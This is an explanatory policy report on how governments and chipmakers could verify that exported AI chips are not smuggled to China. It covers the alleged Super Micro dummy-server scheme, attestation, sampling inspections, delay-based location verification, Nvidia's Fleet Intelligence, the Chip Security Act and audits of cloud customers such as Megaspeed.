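According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed executives at an unnamed Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to the company. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

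Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious and, as the orders grew, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of controlling the auditors' access, arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data centre space for all its servers. Prosecutors say one auditor was out enjoying himself when he should have been at an inspection, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*.

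For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas. The real servers had already gone to China. Sun and another broker reused some of the dummies when a Commerce Department officer came to inspect in December. Surveillance cameras filmed the two men using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers and fix them to the replicas and their boxes. Avellar and Grunewald note that one of the defendants also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The Department of Justice describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection and doesn't say whether the officer believed it.

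Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The court plans to sentence him on 8 September 2027. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸* reports that Chang has yet to appear in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and faces trial in March 2027. The allegations against him remain unproven, although Sun's plea makes it harder to argue that there was no scheme.

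Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, and its chief executive says the company was a victim. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that an investigation led by the company's independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. But a federal grand jury has subpoenaed the company, and Taiwanese authorities detained four of its employees for questioning in a parallel inquiry. An internal investigation in 2024, when the alleged scheme was already under way, reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion (Gerut, 2026).

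### Linking a serial number to a working chip

A sticker identifies a chip only if nobody can move it to something else. After the Super Micro indictment, an inspector who reads 1,000 serial numbers in a warehouse can't assume that the warehouse holds 1,000 chips. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors look for signs of tampering on labels, check that the equipment runs, and confirm that the company's representatives are the people it named in advance.

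Stronger evidence comes from the chip itself. Modern AI chips each contain a unique secret cryptographic key. An inspector can have the machine switched on and send the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key. The manufacturer's records then show which chip has that key. This check is a form of attestation, a cryptographic proof of a device's identity, and a replica with a genuine sticker would fail it. The inspector must also make sure the reply comes from the machine in the room, since a dummy with a network connection could forward the number to a real chip elsewhere.

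Checking every chip this way would take a long time, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening with serial numbers first and then confirming with attestation. Attestation also can't be done on servers still in their boxes, so a buyer that keeps thousands of expensive servers in a warehouse for months deserves more suspicion than one that has plugged them in.

### Watching by camera

An inspection only shows where the chips are on the day of the visit. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors count the chips once and then install security cameras to make sure none leave. Their proposal is meant for agreements between rival states, and they believe governments could start immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in.

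Avellar and Grunewald describe a similar system for exported chips, with live video from fixed cameras. Each camera holds a cryptographic certificate so that the auditor knows which device the video comes from. Each is also in view of at least one other camera, which would film any interference. The auditor controls the encrypted video link and can ask staff to do something unexpected. These precautions are meant to stop an operator from substituting an old recording or AI-generated video. Nuclear inspectors also use laser scanners to detect movement around guarded items, and data centres could do the same.

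If nobody has interfered with the system, video from cameras in the server rooms can show that no one has removed equipment from the area in view, but not that the equipment was genuine to begin with. The recipient has to install the cameras and accept that foreigners will watch its server rooms. Avellar and Grunewald count this as intrusive only during installation, but an operator with government or defence customers might reasonably disagree.

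Where fixed cameras aren't practical, an employee can carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions over a live link. The auditor might ask the employee to hold up a code, turn down a particular aisle or open a certain server. The operator doesn't know the route in advance, so it would have to prepare the whole building to deceive the auditor. A walkthrough takes a few hours of an employee's time, and opening servers causes some disruption. But the auditor can't touch anything, and a good replica may look convincing on video. A walkthrough also misses whatever happened before it began. In the Super Micro case, cameras already running in the warehouse recorded the preparations.

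### Asking for chips back

BIS could inspect some chips without visiting the sites that hold them. It would pick serial numbers at random from a central registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would check them and send them back. Nobody uses this method for export controls yet, and BIS would have to create the registry first.

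A chip that arrives by the deadline was probably in the country when the request came. A smuggler could fly a single chip back from China within two days, but doing this repeatedly for chips in working servers would be expensive and risky. An owner could also send a different chip with the right serial number on it. Embassy staff would need training and equipment to detect this, as well as secure storage.

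Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden on owners would be small, because data centres already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year. BIS could also lend the owner a replacement while it examines the original. The burden may be greater for newer systems that combine 72 GPUs in one rack, where removing a part could interrupt a much larger job. Some owners will also not want to leave their hardware alone with another government's officials, even for a day.

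### How Avellar and Grunewald rate the checks

| Check | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only |
| Auditor-directed video walkthrough | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
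| Random return request | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |

The effectiveness ratings reflect how reliably each check would catch three kinds of adversary: well-funded groups linked to a state, businesses that buy through shell companies, and brokers set up to supply forbidden customers. "High" means all three would find the check difficult to evade. "Medium" means a sophisticated adversary could evade it, and "low" means an adversary with moderate resources could.

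Avellar and Grunewald say in their appendix that these ratings are their own judgement rather than test results. The high rating for on-site inspections seems to assume that inspectors do more than count labels, given that brokers are among the people accused of staging the Super Micro replicas. BIS could partly test the ratings by hiding replicas among real servers and recording how many its inspectors notice.

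### How many chips to check

Inspectors rarely have time to examine every chip, but a fairly small random sample can reveal a large gap. Suppose the imaginary data centre should have 10,000 chips and 500 of them (5%) are missing. If an inspector picks one serial number at random, there is a 95% chance that the chip is there. The chance that 59 randomly chosen chips are all there is 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times, which is just under 5%. So the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. If *m* is the missing share and *n* is the number of chips in the sample:

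chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*

If only 100 chips (1%) are missing, a sample of 59 has just a 45% chance of finding a gap, and the inspector needs to check about 300 for a 95% chance. Dividing 3 by the missing share gives roughly the sample size needed for 95%. If only ten chips are missing, the inspector would have to check about 2,600, more than a quarter of the total, to have the same chance of noticing.

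The size of the data centre makes little difference to these figures. A sample of 59 would work about as well for 100,000 chips, although 5% missing would then mean 5,000 chips. How the inspector spreads the sample matters more. H100s usually come in servers of eight, and smugglers tend to take whole servers, so an inspector who opens eight servers and checks all 64 chips has made only eight independent checks. If 5% of the servers are missing, that inspector has a 34% chance of finding a gap.

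Chips can be missing for innocent reasons. At the replacement rate in the GPU study, a data centre with 10,000 chips would remove about 45 faulty ones a year, so after two years it could be short of almost 1%. It needs records of what it did with the faulty chips. At one point, Nvidia had found only 86,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips. A random sample of seven would then have had a 96% chance of including at least one that was unaccounted for, but Nvidia later said that nearly all the missing chips were in other warehouses.

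The calculation is valid only if the inspector chooses chips at random from a complete list. If the operator chooses which chips to show, or the list leaves out the missing chips, the inspector can see 59 genuine chips however many are missing. The inspector should therefore draw the sample from serial numbers in the manufacturer's or exporter's records. The exporters' monthly reports to BIS aren't sufficient, because they don't have to include serial numbers.

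The formula also assumes that the inspector can recognise a missing chip. If every missing chip has been replaced with a correctly labelled replica, an inspector who reads only labels will find nothing, even after checking all 10,000. If the inspector notices half of the replicas, the chance that 59 checks will reveal a problem when 5% of the chips are missing falls from 95% to 78%, and it takes about 119 checks to get back to 95%.

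An operator can also defeat a sample by moving chips between sites. If inspectors visit two buildings a week apart, the operator can show them some of the same chips twice, with new labels for the second visit. Attestation would expose the duplicates, as would visiting both buildings on the same day. But a genuine chip that has been working at an unauthorised site will pass every test if the operator has time to bring it back. Short notice makes that harder, and so does delay-based location verification, because it can be repeated between visits. This method estimates a chip's distance from a known server by timing the chip's signed reply.

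## Can a chip prove where it is?

Delay-based location verification can prove that a chip is within a certain distance of a known server, but not its exact address. No signal travels faster than light, so a very quick reply to the server can't have come from far away. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made the case for using this method on AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024).

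Satellite positioning (GPS) would be far more precise, but a data centre's walls and metal tend to block the signals, and a chip's owner can fake them. IAPS cites researchers who built a working attack for about $200. Internet addresses are at least as easy to disguise. Both methods rely on equipment the owner controls to report its own position, whereas in a delay-based check the verifier measures the delay.

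### From a signed reply to a distance

The check adds a timer to attestation, the signed proof of identity that inspectors can also use on site:

1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature against a certificate that the manufacturer issued for that chip.
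4. The verifier converts the time into a maximum distance.

The number is random so that the owner can't prepare a signed reply in advance and leave it on a computer near the landmark. A GPU usually can't run this exchange itself, so the server's ordinary processor relays the messages. A later technical outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, warns that this processor must never be able to produce its own signatures. The owner also has to let the messages through the data centre's firewall.

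Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The message has to go there and back, so:

distance ≤ (signal speed × round-trip time) ÷ 2

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most (200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds) ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit.

The chip is usually much closer than the limit because cables rarely run straight, network equipment delays messages, and the chip takes a moment to sign. Landmarks therefore repeat the measurement, typically about 20 times, and use the shortest result.

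IAPS worked through an example with real network times. A Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka, about 400 km away. The round trip takes 9.33 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka and so outside China. If the company instead resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the round trip takes 48.48 milliseconds and the limit grows to 4,848 km, which takes in both Shanghai and Tokyo. The owner can then no longer show that the chip is in Japan, which gives an investigator a reason to ask where the chip is, although the slow reply doesn't prove that it is in China.

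A verifier could allow for radio or laser links, which are faster than fibre, by assuming that signals travel at 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum. No smuggler could exceed that speed. But the maximum distance for the chip that really is in Tokyo would then be 1,400 km, which reaches the Chinese coast. IAPS thinks more than half of the chips that are where their owners say might fail under this stricter assumption.

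### Why slowing the reply doesn't help a smuggler

Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so a round trip would take 13.6 milliseconds even through a perfectly straight fibre. A smuggled chip in Shanghai therefore can't reply to Osaka within the 9.33 milliseconds that the Tokyo chip took. Delaying the reply only makes the chip look further away. Mulligan (2025) says in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that a reply so slow that the chip could be anywhere on Earth would itself suggest tampering. IAPS recommends setting a fixed time limit and treating any chip that replies later as unverified.

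Timing also helps an on-site inspector catch a dummy server that forwards the random number to a genuine chip elsewhere. If the dummy is in Johor and the chip is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the reply takes at least 26 milliseconds, far longer than a chip in the room would normally take.

Verifiers can narrow the search area by combining measurements from several landmarks and assuming that messages travel at ordinary internet speeds. Researchers have used this method with 80 landmarks to locate computers in Europe to within about 100 km. The result is more precise than a simple maximum distance but easier to falsify, because it depends on assumptions that a well-funded adversary can violate. The adversary can shift the estimated position by delaying replies to only some landmarks, or make a chip seem closer than it is by using an unusually fast private line.

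For a chip in Malaysia, the simple version can rule out China. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,000 km from the nearest part of mainland China, so any reply that reaches a landmark there within 20 milliseconds came from outside mainland China. Telling Malaysia from Singapore is harder, because Singapore and Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait, are both about 300 km from Kuala Lumpur. A landmark in Johor Bahru would hardly help, because half a millisecond of ordinary delay adds 50 km to the estimated distance, more than the distance between the two cities. The method can therefore show that a chip licensed for Johor hasn't gone to Shenzhen, but it can't show that the chip is in the licensed building, or even in the right country.

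Bad internet routes also cause false alarms. IAPS found an average round trip of 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. The technical outline advises verifiers to compare readings over hours or days before they accuse anyone. If 1% of the 10,000 chips in the imaginary data centre answer too slowly by chance in each round of checks, one round would flag 100 honest chips. If the verifier acts only on chips that fail three rounds in a row, the expected number of honest chips flagged falls to 0.01, as long as the failures are independent. They often won't be, since a damaged cable would slow down the whole building.

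### Cost and readiness

Engineers have built a rudimentary version of location verification for Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer, the demonstration used servers from Google's cloud service, which suggests that a verifier could rent landmark servers instead of building them. The demonstration shows that the chip can respond to the servers, but not how well the system would work if the chip's owner tried to cheat.

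Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip, would cost less than $1 million. They expect the landmarks to cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. IAPS's original estimate was lower, at under $1 million to set up the whole system and run it for several years, because it assumed only a few dozen cheaper servers. If the network covered a million chips, even the highest figure would come to $12.50 a year per chip, and each chip might sell for tens of thousands of dollars. These estimates don't include the cost of the people who would have to follow up every suspicious reading.

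Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and not invasive, but their paper first appeared as an IAPS report, so it is not an independent assessment of IAPS's idea. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, is more reserved. It concludes that the cost is "feasible but non-trivial" and that the method would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. CSET prefers timing checks, backed by physical inspections, to video inspections, inventory software and requests to send chips in. But it says the method's serious shortcomings have received too little attention.

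### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own location software in December 2025. Customers install a program that sends data about their GPUs to a dashboard on Nvidia's cloud, and the system uses network delays, among other data, to estimate where the GPUs are. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software can't switch a chip off. It was optional at first, and Jacobs thought it would do little against smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

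Nvidia has since made the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for some customers. In November 2026 it began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, which get preferred access to scarce chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* noted that Nvidia still didn't automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

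Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia plans to use the software to confirm the identity and location of chips during BIS inspections, and to make its own visits after delivery. It has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what will happen to a company that ignores it. The requirement also wouldn't obviously apply to a shell company that buys servers from a reseller and never presents itself as a cloud provider.

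### What the timing can't reveal

A chip can reply only when it is switched on and connected, so the method can't track chips in a shipping container or a warehouse. This is a serious gap, because smugglers usually divert chips before anyone installs them, as in the alleged Super Micro scheme.

Timing checks could still have raised an alarm in that case if somebody had kept a register of where each chip was going and when it should first report. Thousands of servers would have arrived in Southeast Asia without any of them replying to a check. A smuggler can also block the messages to a chip running in China, so missing replies are likely to be a more common sign of smuggling than slow ones. But chips also fail to reply for innocent reasons, such as storage or repair, which owners would have to report. Some high-security data centres keep their computers off the internet and would need inspections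 instead.

The method also depends on the key staying inside the chip, because anyone with a copy could answer from an approved location while the chip ran elsewhere. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access could extract the key. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that works on AI risks, told Mulligan that the key is very small and hard to remove because it is part of the chip. Both may be right, since if extracting the key takes highly specialised tools, most resellers would fail but a government might not. Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by physical quirks in its hardware. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but a working system would have to tell hundreds of thousands of chips apart.

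An intruder who takes over the landmark servers can make them report false times. In one study that IAPS cites, an attacker who manipulated a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated position by about 700 km. An error of that size wouldn't make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Malaysia, but it could make a chip near a border appear to be in the wrong country. Kaliningrad, in Russia, is about 100 km from the Polish city of Gdansk.

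Finally, a prompt reply from the right place, like an accurate count, doesn't show who is using the chip.

### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House of Representatives a few days later. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the White House also told officials to explore the location features of AI chips. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0.

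The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for the advanced chips it covers. The 2025 text had allowed 180 days. The requirement applies when a company exports or re-exports a chip, or transfers it within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether anyone has diverted the chip to a country of concern. It must also use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, so companies don't have to invent new ones.

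Timing checks are only one way to comply with the Chip Security Act. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits or inventories at the approved site also count. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" audits don't have to be random or unannounced. Rehman has no legal training, but the concern is reasonable, given how carefully the dummy servers in the Super Micro case were prepared. How much the Act helps against smuggling will depend heavily on which mechanism the Commerce Department chooses.

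Chipmakers would also have to share credible information about possible diversion, and the department would have to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. Their campaign gained momentum in November 2026 from a scandal at Nvidia. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that US officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive close to Jensen Huang of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned and returned 11 days later, and House leaders of both parties backed adding chip restrictions to the defence bill.

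House and Senate leaders agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final version. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last approval came on 3 December from Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee. Her sources said negotiators had made few changes. She describes the requirement as a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so the final version seems to keep the choice between methods.

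As of 5 December 2026, the Act is not law because Congress has not yet passed the defence bill. If the president signs the bill this month with the committee's deadline unchanged, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

### Backdoors and kill switches

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports this, summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review.

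Nvidia's decision to require foreign customers to use Fleet Intelligence has since weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible. It is still uncertain whether timing checks would work on every exported chip and against owners who cheat. But a company could comply with the committee's version through audits if the Commerce Department allowed it, so that uncertainty isn't a strong objection to the Act as a whole.

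Nvidia also objects on grounds of security and trust, saying its chips should have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. Critics fear that hackers could exploit a feature added for the US government, and that foreign customers would avoid chips that Washington can track. Some compare the proposal to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan for a backdoor into encrypted communications.

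Distrust of chip tracking already exists, whatever the merits of the technical argument. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, according to *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. Other governments could have similar suspicions and turn to Huawei, although its chips are less capable.

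Supporters reply that the bill doesn't call for any of this. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from a group that lobbies for the bill, goes further, saying the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. But the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) That wording doesn't stop a company from building a kill switch or another law from requiring one.

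The strength of the privacy objection depends on the design. With a bare timing check, the verifier learns roughly where a chip is but nothing about the data it is processing, so the comparison with the Clipper Chip is weak. Fleet Intelligence collects far more, including how hard each GPU is working, how much power it draws and which software versions the servers run. A partner government could reasonably accept timing checks but refuse Fleet Intelligence on its own ministries' computers.

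Whether tracking makes chips easier to hack also depends on the design. Any new code that handles network messages can contain mistakes. The risk is smaller if the code only signs random numbers and customers can read it. Nvidia says the program customers install for its fleet software is open source, which lets them check what it sends but not what the chip's own firmware does.

Good design can do less to reduce distrust, because a customer who doubts Nvidia's denials today may also doubt its assurances about a location check. Supporters hope that, in return for accepting checks, buyers in Malaysia might be licensed to buy more chips if Washington could see that the chips were staying there. That would happen only if BIS chose to give verified buyers easier terms.

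A kill switch is technically separate from a location check, since the landmark can time a reply without any power over the chip, but some advocates would like to connect the two. IAPS discusses chips that slow down or stop when they can't verify their location, and Newsroom America reports that Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced GPU would need a valid licence before it could connect. That would be much closer to what Nvidia warns about. It would also make errors more harmful. In a system that only reports, a bad internet route leads to a query from an investigator, but if chips shut down automatically, it could disable a hospital's computers in an allied country.

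## How can anyone tell who is using the chips, and for what?

Customers who rent chips use them over the internet. They open an account, upload a program and data, and download the results. A start-up in Singapore and a laboratory in Shanghai can use the same rack in Johor on the same afternoon, and a check of the chips' location would give the same result for both.

### What Megaspeed's records show

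Reuters reviewed internal records from Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company at the centre of the Nvidia scandal. The records list 110 contracts and other transactions from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), but that total overstates the business because it includes deposits, loans and overlapping deals. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns, appears repeatedly as a customer. In March 2025, Megaspeed recorded refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

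Another agreement with Apex, for $1.1 billion, added 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (one petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). Separately, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered 249 modules with Nvidia's GB300 chips in July 2025. Dividing 44,820 by 249 gives exactly 180 petaflops per module, the speed of a 72-GPU Blackwell rack working on 16-bit numbers, so Megaspeed was probably buying these racks to serve Apex. If so, Apex was due to get at least 717 million TPP, about 60 times the 12 million limit that BIS introduced the following year.

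An auditor could learn a lot from matches like this, but they show who was going to pay for the computing, not who used it. Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, who ultimately used all the equipment or whether anyone obtained the necessary US licences. Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell's $3.6 billion deals* points out that the records also don't prove that Chinese companies used the chips remotely or that any hardware went to China.

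The official findings are narrower still. On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them anything covered by the EAR, and BIS will normally refuse it. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but didn't say that any took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls, and Alibaba says Apex has never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

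Singapore's police are investigating whether servers that companies declared for Malaysia later went elsewhere. They found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed offences over those declarations, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). The authorities gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company and barred her from returning. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

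US officials suspect Alice Huang, a former executive, of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 12 November that the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026). Even proof that she spied would not show whose programs ran on Megaspeed's chips.

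### Tracing a customer's owners

Most exporters' KYC checks consist of collecting documents. The exporter asks for the buyer's name, address, date of incorporation, affiliations and financial statements, and may compare them with the local business register. Avellar and Grunewald propose a more thorough check for high-risk sales, in which the exporter would also collect:

- the buyer's parent companies, subsidiaries and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own it), with their percentage shares
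- the names of its directors, top executives and large shareholders
- the intended use of the chips and the address where they will run
- a statement that the buyer won't use them for military purposes or weapons of mass destruction

The exporter would then check these names against the US government's lists of restricted parties. Before 23 November, a search of the Entity List for Apex would have found nothing. Tracing its ownership would have been more useful. Apex's immediate parent is Cloud Intelligence (Cayman) Holding, and its ultimate parent is Alibaba Group Holding, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). Alibaba Group Holding is also incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so records of only where each company was incorporated would show no link to China. The November rule is instead based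 on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, which for Alibaba is Hangzhou.

Apex is an easy case because Alibaba did not hide its ownership. A buyer can hide who owns it by using nominees, who hold shares on someone else's behalf, or a chain of shell companies in places with secretive registers. Commercial software can search company filings for hidden links, but can't find those missing from its data. Avellar and Grunewald rate the thorough check as moderately effective and recommend it for screening buyers before a sale rather than for monitoring them afterwards.

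Exporters must also look for red flags, which are signs that goods may be going to the wrong user or use. BIS's examples include an order that doesn't fit the buyer's needs and equipment that wouldn't suit the declared location. An exporter can't avoid responsibility by "self-blinding", such as by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the chips.

Megaspeed's accounts might have prompted questions about where its money came from. Its assets grew roughly 90-fold between late 2023 and 2024, to almost $3 billion, and its revenue went from nothing to more than $294 million, according to the Associated Press. Rapid growth isn't proof of wrongdoing, since the AI boom has produced many young cloud companies with large debts, but it is a good reason to ask.

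Malaysian corporate records may contain part of the answer in Megaspeed's case. In June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment and other assets to Apex as security, so Apex could claim them if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. The investment firm Culper Research alleges that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex. Culper stood to profit from a fall in Nvidia's share price, so its allegation needs independent support. But the pledge itself is on record, and an exporter that asked only who owned Speedmatrix's shares would have missed it.

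The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that after the scandal broke, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked on television, "Did Nvidia know their client?" Commerce Department investigators had requested Nvidia's records on Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Yet Speedmatrix's order for the 249 GB300 modules is dated July. It went to Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker with ownership links to the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur. Reuters could not confirm delivery, but the order shows that a buyer turned away by one supplier can try another, which may not know about the refusal.

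These checks can also burden honest data centres. After the November rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. An executive at one cloud provider complained that there was "no guidance on execution" as the 90-day deadline for existing contracts approached.

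### Auditing the checks

A KYC audit checks whether the seller collected the right documents, searched the right lists and investigated any red flags. BIS might accredit the auditors. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that sellers submit their KYC reports in a standard format, so that a BIS computer system can compare them with export licences and shipping records. If the shipping records show that a company received 3,000 chips but no seller has filed a report on it, the system would alert an official.

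The comparison matters because sellers would probably have to report only customers that bought more than a certain number of chips. A seller could avoid scrutiny by not reporting that a customer had passed this threshold. A customer could also stay below it by ordering through several companies, which the system would detect only if its records showed that the companies had the same owner.

Avellar and Grunewald also rate these audits as moderately effective. An audit can catch a careless or dishonest seller, but if a customer's forged ownership documents are good enough to fool a careful seller, they may fool the auditor too.

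### Comparing the work with the business

Auditors can also check whether a customer's stated plans fit the kind of company it is. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biology laboratory that uses an unusually large amount of computing power. The laboratory may have a good explanation, such as a new project on protein structures, but the auditor has reason to ask.

To limit the work, a cloud provider could check only customers that use more than a set number of GPU-hours in a quarter (one GPU running for one hour is one GPU-hour). Avellar and Grunewald still rate the method's effectiveness as low, because a sophisticated buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business would justify heavy use. They recommend it for countries where the risk of diversion is low, or in combination with other checks.

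Apex would pass this test because its audited accounts described its business as "providing procurement activities", which could include buying billions of dollars' worth of computing power. But a procurement company buys things for others to use, so the auditor would still have to find out who the users were.

### Counting the computing power

A cloud provider can measure how much computing power each customer received more reliably than it can judge the customer's intentions. The total number of operations that a customer's programs carried out is:

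operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the program actually achieves. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, half its speed on 8-bit numbers. If a customer uses 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds, the total is:

(9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (2.592 × 10^6) × 1,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10^24 operations

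The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumed that a general-purpose model posed a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This customer would need almost ten months to reach that figure, or about one month with all 10,000 chips in the imaginary data centre.

The provider already knows the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours, because it needs them for the bill. Utilisation is harder to determine because it depends on the customer's program. At 20% the total would be 5 × 10^23, and at 60% it would be 1.5 × 10^24. Ordinary monitoring software reports a "GPU utilisation" figure, but this usually shows how much of the time the chip was busy, not how close it came to its peak speed.

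However, the provider can calculate the maximum number of operations the customer could have run by assuming 100% utilisation. The maximum is 2.6 × 10^24 operations for 16-bit work and twice that for 8-bit work. Nobody has to look at the customer's program or data to calculate it.

A "compute provisioning audit" is Avellar and Grunewald's term for a review of how much capacity a cloud provider supplied to each customer. They consider the method new to export controls, moderately effective and relatively invasive. An auditor could compare contracts and invoices with the logs of the software that assigns chips to customers. An auditor who only added up the contracts might count the same chips twice. Megaspeed's records, for example, include about $300 million in cloud services agreements between its own Singaporean and Malaysian subsidiaries.

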